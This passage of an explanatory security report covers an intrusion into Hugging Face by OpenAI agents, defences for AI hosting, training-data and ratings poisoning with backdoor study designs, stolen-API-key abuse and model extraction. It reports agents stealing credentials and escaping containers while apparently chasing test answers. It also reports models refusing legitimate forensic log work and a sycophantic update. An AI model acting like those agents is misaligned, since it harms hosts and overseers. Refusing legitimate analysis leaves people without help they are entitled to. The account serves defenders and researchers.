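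The July disclosure described two flaws that allowed code to run. Hugging Face's fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. The summary of that account shows that the HDF5 file was used only to read data, so a defence that blocked unexpected programs would have missed the first theft of passwords.

### What the agents reached

In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers. They installed a script that checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. The agents therefore didn't need their own server, and traffic to a well-known website rarely sets off an alarm.

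The agents used the workers to collect temporary credentials from the metadata service, as Wiz had done. They gained complete control of at least one node. They also took a key for the company's VPN, which gave them a route to 181 devices on its internal network, according to noze. Another stolen key let them forge login tokens that Hugging Face's systems accepted.

The agents' most valuable find was a credential for a tool that connected Hugging Face's clusters. Someone had mistakenly given the tool's account full administrator rights. noze says this opened several clusters to the agents. OpenAI's report confirms only administrator-level access to one connected cluster and the creation of a highly privileged pod in another. In under 13 hours, the agents had gone from running code in one pod to controlling machines in more than one cluster.

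The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and changed one of them. That change started an automatic build, which confirmed that the agents could run code there too. Nobody merged the change into the company's software, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its published packages or with public models.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agents read five customer datasets (all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark called CyberGym) and some records of search queries. The agents accessed little customer data mainly because they were looking only for the answers to a test. A thief with the same credentials would have had good reason to look for private models and business data.

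Private repositories on Hugging Face can hold other people's secrets, as Together AI's exposed prompt samples showed. Stealing a private model can also leak data, since the model may have memorised some of its training documents.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and says that this system flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. According to noze, the company later admitted in a report that several tools had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody had recognised how serious they were together. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late. The agents were busiest on Saturday 11 July, when they carried out 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the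 week.

The security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July and then had to work out what the agents had taken. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the investigators first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. Running it there also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from going to another company.

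The agents had compressed and scrambled the data they sent out, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators eventually recovered. The analysis mattered because a company that doesn't know which passwords were stolen has to replace all of them.

OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity in its research systems, and the next day the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI's first public statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate but incomplete, because Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own systems six days earlier.

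### A fix that did not cover every service

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset workers, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. SANS, a security training organisation, says the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell stray benchmark code from real malware.

According to noze, Hugging Face also blocked pods across the cluster from reaching the metadata service, but only after the intrusion. Wiz had recommended this in 2024, and Hugging Face said then that it had resolved the issues. The earlier fix most likely protected the servers that run customers' models but not those that process datasets. Hugging Face's reply to Wiz fits this, since it mentions stronger separation only for the areas that use models. A company that repairs one service should check all its others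 for the same weakness, including those that don't seem to run customers' code.

### Safer file formats

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format, which stores a model's numbers with a short description of how to arrange them. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so loading a file gives an attacker no direct way to run code. A pickle scanner, by contrast, has to detect malicious code that an attacker may have disguised. The security company Trail of Bits has audited safetensors.

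Using the format takes little effort for a new model, but owners of old models have to convert them. Hugging Face considered banning pickle but kept it, with scans and warnings, because so many developers still used it. The company acknowledged that this placed a burden on its engineers. It also advised customers not to use pickle in production, which is sensible advice for anyone who downloads a model too.

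Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. Some models come with separate Python code, which the host may also have to run. The HDF5 file in the 2026 attack used an ordinary feature of the format to make the worker read the wrong file. It contained no code, so the worker also needed limits on which files it could open.

### Servers that trust what they receive

Pickle can be dangerous even when every model file is safe. A large model may run on several machines, whose programs have to exchange data. Programmers often send Python objects in pickle form because it is convenient. The receiving program then rebuilds the objects (deserialisation), so an attacker who can connect to it can send it code to run.

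Other languages have similar problems. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on Artifactory, a program that stored software packages for OpenAI's researchers, by giving it a Ruby package. Artifactory rebuilt the objects inside the package before checking that this was safe.

Developers can avoid this by exchanging plain data in a fixed format and rejecting anything unexpected. This is more work than using pickle because they have to write code to convert each kind of object. They should also keep the connection off the public internet and require the programs to authenticate each other, but neither measure is enough by itself once an attacker controls one machine in the group.

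An inference server that accepts links to images may fetch any address a customer supplies. The customer can then give it an internal address, such as the metadata service's, and make it fetch information that the customer could not reach directly. This attack is called server-side request forgery. The server should therefore refuse internal addresses, including when an outside address redirects to one.

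### Containers and virtual machines

Containers on one machine share its kernel, the central part of the operating system. The kernel controls access to memory, files and hardware, so a flaw in it can let a program escape from its container and take over the machine.

On 19 July, agents on OpenAI's research systems escaped a container and gained full control of the node, in activity separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. They found that the machine's Linux kernel had a recently published flaw, CVE-2026-53362, then downloaded code that exploited it and adapted the code to the machine.

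AI platforms have an additional risk because their containers need access to GPUs. The software that connects a container to a GPU runs partly on the host, with high privileges. A bug in that software can let a customer escape the container even if the kernel has no known flaw.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines. This usually makes escape harder, but each virtual machine needs memory for its own operating system and takes longer to start than a container. Micro virtual machines reduce this overhead by leaving out most of the features of an ordinary computer. OpenAI required them for the research service involved in the incident.

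Running customers' code in virtual machines would not have solved Hugging Face's main problem, which was that the code could obtain a credential with administrator rights. That credential worked wherever an agent could reach the clusters over the network, and a virtual machine can also get credentials from the metadata service if the host allows it.

### Leftover data and flipped bits in GPU memory

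When two customers use the same GPU in turn, the second may receive memory the first has just used. Unless that memory is cleared, the second customer's program can read what remains, which might include part of a prompt or answer. Clearing the memory between customers prevents this but takes a little time.

Customers who use the same GPU simultaneously may also be able to damage each other's data. Memory cells hold tiny electric charges, and reading the same rows repeatedly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker does this deliberately to change a bit in the victim's memory from 0 to 1 or the reverse, without needing permission to write there.

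The effect on a model depends on which bit changes. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number in this form:

weight = ± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f* / 1024)

Here *e* is a five-bit exponent and *f* is a ten-bit fraction. Changing the last bit of *f* alters the weight by less than 0.1%, which nobody is likely to notice. Changing the first bit of *e* from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ = 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The model may use that weight for every token it processes, so changing this one bit could ruin its answers.

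Number formats with a narrower range limit the damage. In an 8-bit whole number, for instance, one flipped bit can change the weight by at most about half the format's range. Error-correcting memory protects more directly by storing extra bits that let the hardware repair one error, and usually detect two, in each small block. This uses some of the memory or makes it slower, and an attacker who can cause several errors in one block may still get past it.

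### What separation costs

The table compares the main ways to keep customers apart.

| Defence | What it stops | Main cost | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Code hidden in a file of weights | Converting old models | Attacks through datasets, separate code or the software that reads the files |
| Sandboxing, which limits the files, network addresses and system functions a program can use | Many attacks that start with a malicious upload | Some legitimate models and datasets stop working | Misuse of anything the sandbox still allows |
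| Virtual machines | Most escapes through a flaw in a shared kernel | More memory and slower starts | Flaws in the hypervisor; stolen credentials |
| Dedicated hardware | Attacks by other customers through shared memory or processors | Paying for idle machines | Attacks on shared registries, networks and management tools |
| Fast patching | Attacks on known flaws | Interruptions, and updates that break something | Attacks on flaws nobody has reported |
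| Narrow, short-lived credentials | The spread of an attack from one service to others | More work to set up and maintain | Theft of whatever the compromised service needs to read |

Dedicated hardware is by far the most expensive option for a small customer. A customer whose app keeps a GPU busy for two hours a day pays for 24, so each useful hour costs 12 times as much as it would if the customer paid only for time used. That expense can be reasonable for hospital records, but most businesses can't justify it for ordinary chats. Dedicated hardware also doesn't stop the host from reading the data; preventing that is the purpose of protected hardware.

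Fast patching has become more important because agents can try known attacks so quickly. Most of the actions in the Hugging Face intrusion failed, as Forlini notes, but on 11 July the agents averaged more than five actions a minute. At that speed, they could try many routes that a human intruder might have skipped as too unlikely to work.

For a host that already runs customers' code in containers, limiting credentials is probably the best place to start. Wiz and the agents began with different flaws, but both got from one pod to the wider platform mainly by using credentials the pod should not have been able to obtain. Rapid7 recommends denying dataset workers broad access to cloud credentials and cluster tokens, and watching for workers that read passwords or contact the metadata service. Tailscale, whose VPN the agents used, says that identifying each program when it connects, instead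 of storing a reusable key, could have reduced the risk.

A customer can't inspect any of this from outside. It can ask whether its models run in a separate virtual machine and whether uploaded code can reach the metadata service. It can also delete private models and datasets it no longer needs, and replace its access tokens after a break-in, as Hugging Face advised its users to do. Tokens should never go into a public dataset. An agent found 14 tokens in one that belonged to ordinary users, and at least some of them gave the agent permission to upload files in those users' names.

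## Tampering with a model through training data and user feedback

In data poisoning, an attacker plants bad examples in the data a model trains on. The target is the model, whereas the dataset that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face exploited the software that opened it. Poisoning can succeed even when all the software works correctly and nobody has broken into anything.

In pretraining, the longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, the company fine-tunes it on selected examples and ratings so that it answers questions, uses tools and refuses dangerous requests. Pretraining data is easier to poison because there is too much text for anyone to read. Companies choose post-training data more carefully, but some of it comes from users and contractors.

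Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests don't include the trigger, so the model passes them.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that three of four attacks lasted through post-training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. For a large model, 0.1% is hundreds of millions of tokens, so attacks seemed less practical as models grew.

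*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the number of poisoned documents in the training data matters more than their share. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

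Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Anthropic says the team chose this fairly harmless behaviour because it is easy to measure straight after pretraining. More dangerous behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code, often can't be measured reliably until the model has been trained further.

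The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th token, given the text before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Random text has a high perplexity because each token is hard to predict. The team had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the results. An increase in perplexity of 50 made the text noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training.

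The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, a share more than 20 times as large, but the attack worked no better on that model.

A likely explanation is that clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more clean text does little to correct what the model has learned about it. This fits the timing of the gibberish, which usually began after a model had seen roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, however much clean text came between them.

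A model's general quality does depend on the poisoned share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, used larger shares of poison and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law:

damage ≈ *C* × *s*^*a*

where *s* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* are constants for a given model and stage of training. In simple theories *a* is 2, so halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter. The measured values were not whole numbers, which the researchers attribute to rare but influential examples in the data. Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs more poison as the dataset grows. Someone who only wants a response to a rare phrase may not.

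### Harmful behaviour and later training

The largest model in the October 2025 experiment had 13 billion parameters. Many commercial models are larger and learn from much more text per parameter. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

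In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dangerous behaviour planted during pretraining would survive a full course of later training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that write computer commands. The backdoor made an agent write a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker could change that script at any time, so a single successful trigger could give them control of the user's machine.

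The most effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as changelogs, forum answers and notes on software changes, and stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", which a person working on that company's machines might type anyway.

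| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The figures are the share of test prompts for which the agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. In a single attempt, the largest model did so 51% of the time with the file path and 2% with the rare string. Results varied a lot between training runs, ranging from 24% to 84% for the middle model with the file path.

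A dangerous backdoor can survive clean post-training, and in this experiment the larger models were more vulnerable. But the attack poisoned 0.1% of the data, which was roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also made five runs with only 250 documents, and the attack never worked. With 2,500 documents, the largest model responded to the rare string on 1.4% of prompts.

For this behaviour, the attack's success may depend on more than the number of documents. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but on only 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Each result comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of the difference. Still, nobody has shown that a small, fixed number of documents is enough to plant a dangerous backdoor during pretraining.

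Some backdoors disappear in later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the attacker poisoned 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, or about 90 of 4,500. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. But later preference training on clean data, which teaches a model which of two answers is better, deactivated the backdoor.

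Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, and it hardly affected their backdoor. The results may differ because the preference data teach models to refuse harmful requests, which directly corrects a model that obeys them but has little to do with a strange command linked to a file path. A company therefore can't rely on its usual safety training to remove a backdoor it doesn't know about.

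### Getting poison into the training data

In these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned data directly into the training set. A real attacker has to publish it somewhere and hope that it ends up there. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely this is for comments posted on other people's websites, using pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in open training sets.

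P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Of the sampled pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. At those rates, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data, which an automated program could do.

The attack would probably be harder than this suggests. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents were much longer, so 250 comments may not be enough. Graf and colleagues also simulated the comments instead of posting them, and on a real site moderators or spam filters would remove some.

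They then tested whether planted comments could make a model favour one company over another, such as Pfizer over Moderna. When comments made up 0.1% of the training text, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the rates were 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one. Larger models lost more of the bias than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The bias had no trigger, so it affected ordinary answers, which later training could correct more easily.

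People are already trying to influence training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding articles in Common Crawl from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab thinks the network almost certainly aims to shape what language models say.

Some opponents of AI companies also publish poisoned data as a protest. Poison Fountain, for example, gives web crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found defects in 66.5% of a sample of its code, yet 93.6% of the code would pass a public filter for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filter checks the format of code but not whether it is correct.

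Little of this material seems to have reached training data so far. Zhang and colleagues found only 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. They found another 550 documents there from "tarpits", which waste a crawler's time with endless generated pages. FineWeb, a published training set, contained one tarpit page. They did not test whether any of these pages had changed a model.

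### One user's ratings

Attackers can also tamper with a model through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in chat apps. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) investigated whether one ordinary user could use these ratings to teach a model something false.

A user can rate the model's answers but can't write them, so the attacker first has to get the model to produce the false statement. The researchers did this by asking it to flip a coin and give a true answer for heads or a false one for tails. The attacker gives the false answer a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. Training on this feedback makes the false answer more likely, and the change can carry over to questions that don't mention a coin. The coin flip matters because training can't reward a false answer the model never gives, and has little effect if the model already gives it every time.

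The researchers simulated the ratings and trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them supplied by the attacker. One false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in the African jungle. Given a true and a false statement about it, the original model chose the false one 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

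These are large shifts, but guessing between two choices would give 50%, so at 51% the model was choosing the true and false answers about equally often. The invented animal appeared in open-ended answers only when the researchers used much more poisoned data. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model repeated the claim 16% of the time. The attack was also weaker under direct preference optimisation (DPO), another common training method, where the model made the false choice about 11% of the time and gave false open-ended answers about 5% of the time.

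The attack worked better when it encouraged something the model could already do. The researchers rewarded code that connects to a website without checking its security certificate, which lets an attacker impersonate the site. After training, the model wrote such code in 60% of its open-ended answers. Training with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones also made the model choose a false claim about financial news 73% of the time in the two-choice test, up from 34% before training.

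Hillel and colleagues did not attack a commercial service, whose operator may filter ratings or combine them with other signals. But ratings do affect commercial models. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

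In this case, large numbers of users had rewarded answers they liked and nobody was attacking ChatGPT, so it is not evidence that one person could do the same. It does show that ratings can change a product used by millions and that the change can get past a company's checks. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

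### Fine-tuning services

A business that pays for a private fine-tuned model uploads a file of example questions and answers, and the provider's software screens the file for forbidden content. The provider then trains a copy of the model, or a small add-on to its weights, which only that customer can use. A poisoned file therefore doesn't affect other customers directly, but the private model may serve thousands of people who use the customer's app.

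The attacker may be a customer who wants a model without safety rules, or a contractor who slips bad examples into an honest customer's training file. Souly and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning on an open Llama model and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service for the latter. They trained the models to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse other harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased Llama's clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

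GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and OpenAI may screen files differently now. But any screening that checks examples one at a time can miss harm that is visible only in the pattern they form together. A script that skips a certificate check is normal when a developer is testing a program, but a hundred such scripts can teach a model to skip the check everywhere. An odd phrase also looks innocent in one example, and only a comparison with other examples would reveal that it always comes before the same kind of answer.

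Providers can instead search the whole file for repeated phrases and groups of similar examples. They can also test the trained model with harmful requests and compare its answers with the original model's. This should catch a customer who has removed the safety rules completely, but it could miss a backdoor, because Souly and colleagues' models still refused harmful requests without the trigger. Checking the model's answers during use can catch harmful output whatever the trigger is, but the provider then has to process more of the customer's conversations.

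### Models that repeat their training data

Training can also expose the people whose text a company uses, because models memorise some of it. A model is more likely to repeat a passage word for word if the passage appears many times in the training data.

In a 2023 experiment, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, including passages copied verbatim from its training data, some with people's contact details. Blocking that request removes one way to extract the text, but the text remains in the model's weights.

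Hu and colleagues' backdoor relied on the same ability. Their agents reproduced an exact web address from pretraining after three further stages of clean training. But that address appeared in thousands of documents. A model is much less likely to repeat the woman's blood test results if she described them in only one chat.

By the end of 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini used consumers' chats for training unless the user turned off a setting. Providers usually exclude data from business accounts and programming interfaces from training by default. A user's ChatGPT setting does not affect a separate health app that uses an OpenAI model. The app maker's terms and its contract with OpenAI determine what happens to text entered there.

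Opting out generally applies to future training. It can't remove a chat from a model already trained on it, and it doesn't stop the company from storing the chat for other purposes, so an intruder could still steal it. Some services also treat rating an answer as permission to use the whole conversation, so users should check the policy before they rate one. For a sensitive chat, it is safest to opt out before starting and not to rate the answers.

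### Keeping poison out

A company can make poisoning harder by recording where its data came from (provenance) and using more text from sources it trusts, although a trusted website can still be hacked. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page made at different times to spot new comments. These steps are fairly cheap, but they can discard useful text, since many good technical answers come from strangers on forums.

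Filters are good at removing obvious gibberish, but they have to catch nearly everything to stop an attack. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through can publish 25,000. Filters are also weak against fluent but false text. Some companies have a model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the less natural kinds of poison, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

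The simplest defence for ratings is to limit how many each user can contribute. If the limit were five per training round, the attacker who needed 100 ratings for the false financial news would need 20 accounts. The company can make those accounts harder to get, for example by using ratings only from accounts with a long history. It could also ignore ratings of answers whose wording came from the prompt, which would block the coin trick but lose some honest feedback.

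Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on the influence of each record. Suppose two datasets differ in only one record. A training method is differentially private if, for every possible set of results:

P(result with the record) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(result without it)

The same bound must hold with the two datasets swapped, and practical versions also allow a small probability of failure. Companies can meet this guarantee by limiting how much each example can change the weights and adding random noise. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. If *ε* is 1, one record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, which also limits how much a model can memorise from that record.

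The protection weakens quickly as an attacker controls more records, because the limit for *k* records is *e*^(*kε*). With 250 documents and an *ε* of 1, the limit is *e*²⁵⁰, which provides no protection. Reducing *ε* to 0.01 would lower the limit to about 12, but the noise required would probably make the model much worse. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to protecting people's chats than to stopping web poisoning. It can help against malicious ratings if the company counts everything from one user as a single record, although someone with many accounts would still count as many users.

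Tests after training are essential for catching problems like flattery, and OpenAI added a test for flattery after the April 2025 update. These tests are much less useful against backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests, and the finished agents never wrote the malicious command in a test of 300 ordinary tasks. To detect a backdoor, a tester would have to guess the trigger or find signs of it inside the model.

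Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage because attackers must choose their documents before the company inspects the data and the finished model. This advantage helps only if the company knows what to look for. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the model can do. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to run a command, so the company can require a person's approval for risky commands or run them in a sandbox. These are largely the same precautions that limit the damage from prompt injection, so a company that already uses them for its agents has some protection from backdoors too.

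## Stolen API keys and models copied through the API

Attackers can also misuse an AI service through the API that honest customers use. Some use a stolen API key and leave its owner with the bill. Others collect a model's answers to train a competing model, and some of them also get access through stolen keys.

### The Azure key resellers

In late July 2024, Microsoft found that a group it calls Storm-2139 was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules forbid. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. The details come mainly from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), so they are one side's allegations.

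An Azure key is a random string of 52 letters and digits. Even if all the letters were lower case, there would be 36⁵², or about 10⁸¹, possible keys. That is too many to guess, so thieves look for keys that their owners have left exposed. Developers sometimes write a key into a program and then publish the code, and thieves run software that searches public code for them.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says that the group collected exposed credentials from public sources. But in its complaint, Microsoft says it doesn't know exactly how the group got all the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data. The group probably got some of the keys from public code, but not necessarily all of them.

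Phone apps are another source of stolen keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and searched them for keys. The maker of the health app should therefore keep its key on its own server rather than in the app.

Storm-2139 used two programs to turn stolen keys into a product. One, called de3u, gave buyers a simple page for making images without writing code. The other was a reverse proxy, a server that passed each request to Azure and sent back the image. It worked much like a router, but with stolen keys, and it also logged the buyers' prompts. Some members of the group sold access at different prices for different levels of service.

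The buyers made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. De3u showed them when Microsoft's filter had rejected a prompt, which helped them learn what would get through. The group's software could also remove the hidden data that marked an image as AI-generated. Three of the seven users in the complaint apparently made nothing that broke the rules. They may just have wanted the service without paying its normal price.

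### What the lawsuit achieved

Microsoft filed its first complaint on 19 December 2024 against ten people it could not yet identify, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. After the filings became public in January, members began blaming one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators.

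The lawsuit disrupted the group and exposed some of its members, but replacing the stolen keys probably did more to protect the victims. Microsoft says in its complaint that the group would have kept using the keys after September 2024, three months before the lawsuit, if the company had not cancelled them. Versions of the proxy's code were also in online repositories, and one defendant had adapted it to work with Google's cloud.

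### What a stolen key costs

Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking. In its complaint, Microsoft says the group used up money in customers' accounts, but it doesn't say how much each customer lost. It values the stolen services only at more than $5,000, the minimum loss for its claim under US computer-crime law. It also seeks damages of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of bypassing its controls, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million in total. That total is a legal penalty and doesn't measure anyone's bill.

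The bill depends on how fast the thief uses the key and how long the owner takes to notice:

loss = tokens per day × price per token × days

Anthropic describes a case in which criminals used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a thief used such a key for 500 million tokens a day at $10 per million, three weeks of use would cost the owner $105,000. A spending cap of $100 a day would limit the loss to $2,100.

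Once a thief has used up the spending cap, the owner's customers get no answers either. Giving each application its own key and cap keeps one theft from stopping all of them. The owner should also check that the cap blocks requests, since a limit that only sends a warning email won't help if nobody reads it until Monday. A cap also limits only the money spent. In the three-week case, the victim's key was used to attack other organisations, and even a small budget can pay for some of that.

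### The LiteLLM compromise

An app maker that buys from several model companies often keeps all its API keys in one program, which makes that program a good target. LiteLLM, the open-source router, is one of the most popular programs of this kind. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python packages.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software. The developers' build system was not set to run a specific version of Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, believe that a tampered copy of Trivy read the passwords stored in the same environment (*Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). One of these passwords allowed its holder to publish on PyPI, and it was long-lived, so it still worked when the attackers used it.

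According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, where programs usually keep API keys, and sent what they found to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the affected file, but Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing version 1.82.8 was enough.

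LiteLLM says the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, or until about 11:19. But Integrity360, a security company, reports that researchers discovered the malware at 11:48, after a bug in it crashed their system. LiteLLM also says that anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 may be affected. It makes sense to use the 16:00 cutoff, since replacing a key unnecessarily does little harm.

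Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it specified the exact version of every package. Some developers who had never chosen LiteLLM were at risk, since other AI tools install it automatically. LiteLLM told everyone affected to replace all the secrets on their machines, including those unrelated to AI.

Pinning software to exact versions would probably have blocked the tampered scanner too, but pinned software also misses security fixes until somebody updates it. LiteLLM now plans to wait before adopting new versions, which gives others time to notice a bad one.

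Its other main change is to use short-lived credentials for publishing, and to run security scans and releases in separate environments. A tampered scanner would then find no publishing password to steal. Short-lived credentials also work for AI services. Microsoft advises customers to replace API keys in important systems with logins through Entra ID, its identity service, which issues temporary tokens. But API keys remain the default for most Azure services, so customers have to switch themselves. Temporary tokens give little protection while malware is still on the machine, because it can steal each new one.

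### Recovering part of a model with algebra

A customer can't download a closed model's weights, but the model's answers contain information about them. If the service reveals enough detail, an attacker can recover some of the weights almost exactly.

To choose the next token, a language model first reduces the text so far to a list of *d* numbers, *h*. Its last layer, a table of weights *W*, turns these into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

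*z* = *W* × *h*

The vocabulary might contain 100,000 tokens while *d* is only 4,000, so each list of 100,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,000 columns of *W*. Once an attacker has collected lists for 4,000 different prompts, every new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. This reveals *d*, which companies often keep secret. The lists also reveal *W* itself, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

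*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) used this method to recover the last layer of some of OpenAI's commercial models. The attack relied on two developer features. One showed the scores of the most likely tokens, and the other let customers raise any token's score, so an attacker could bring each token in turn into the visible list. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

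The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the example above, it has 400 million weights, or 0.4% of a model with 100 billion. A thief with only that layer could not run the model, so companies that want to copy the abilities of a competitor's model use a different method.

### Distillation through false accounts

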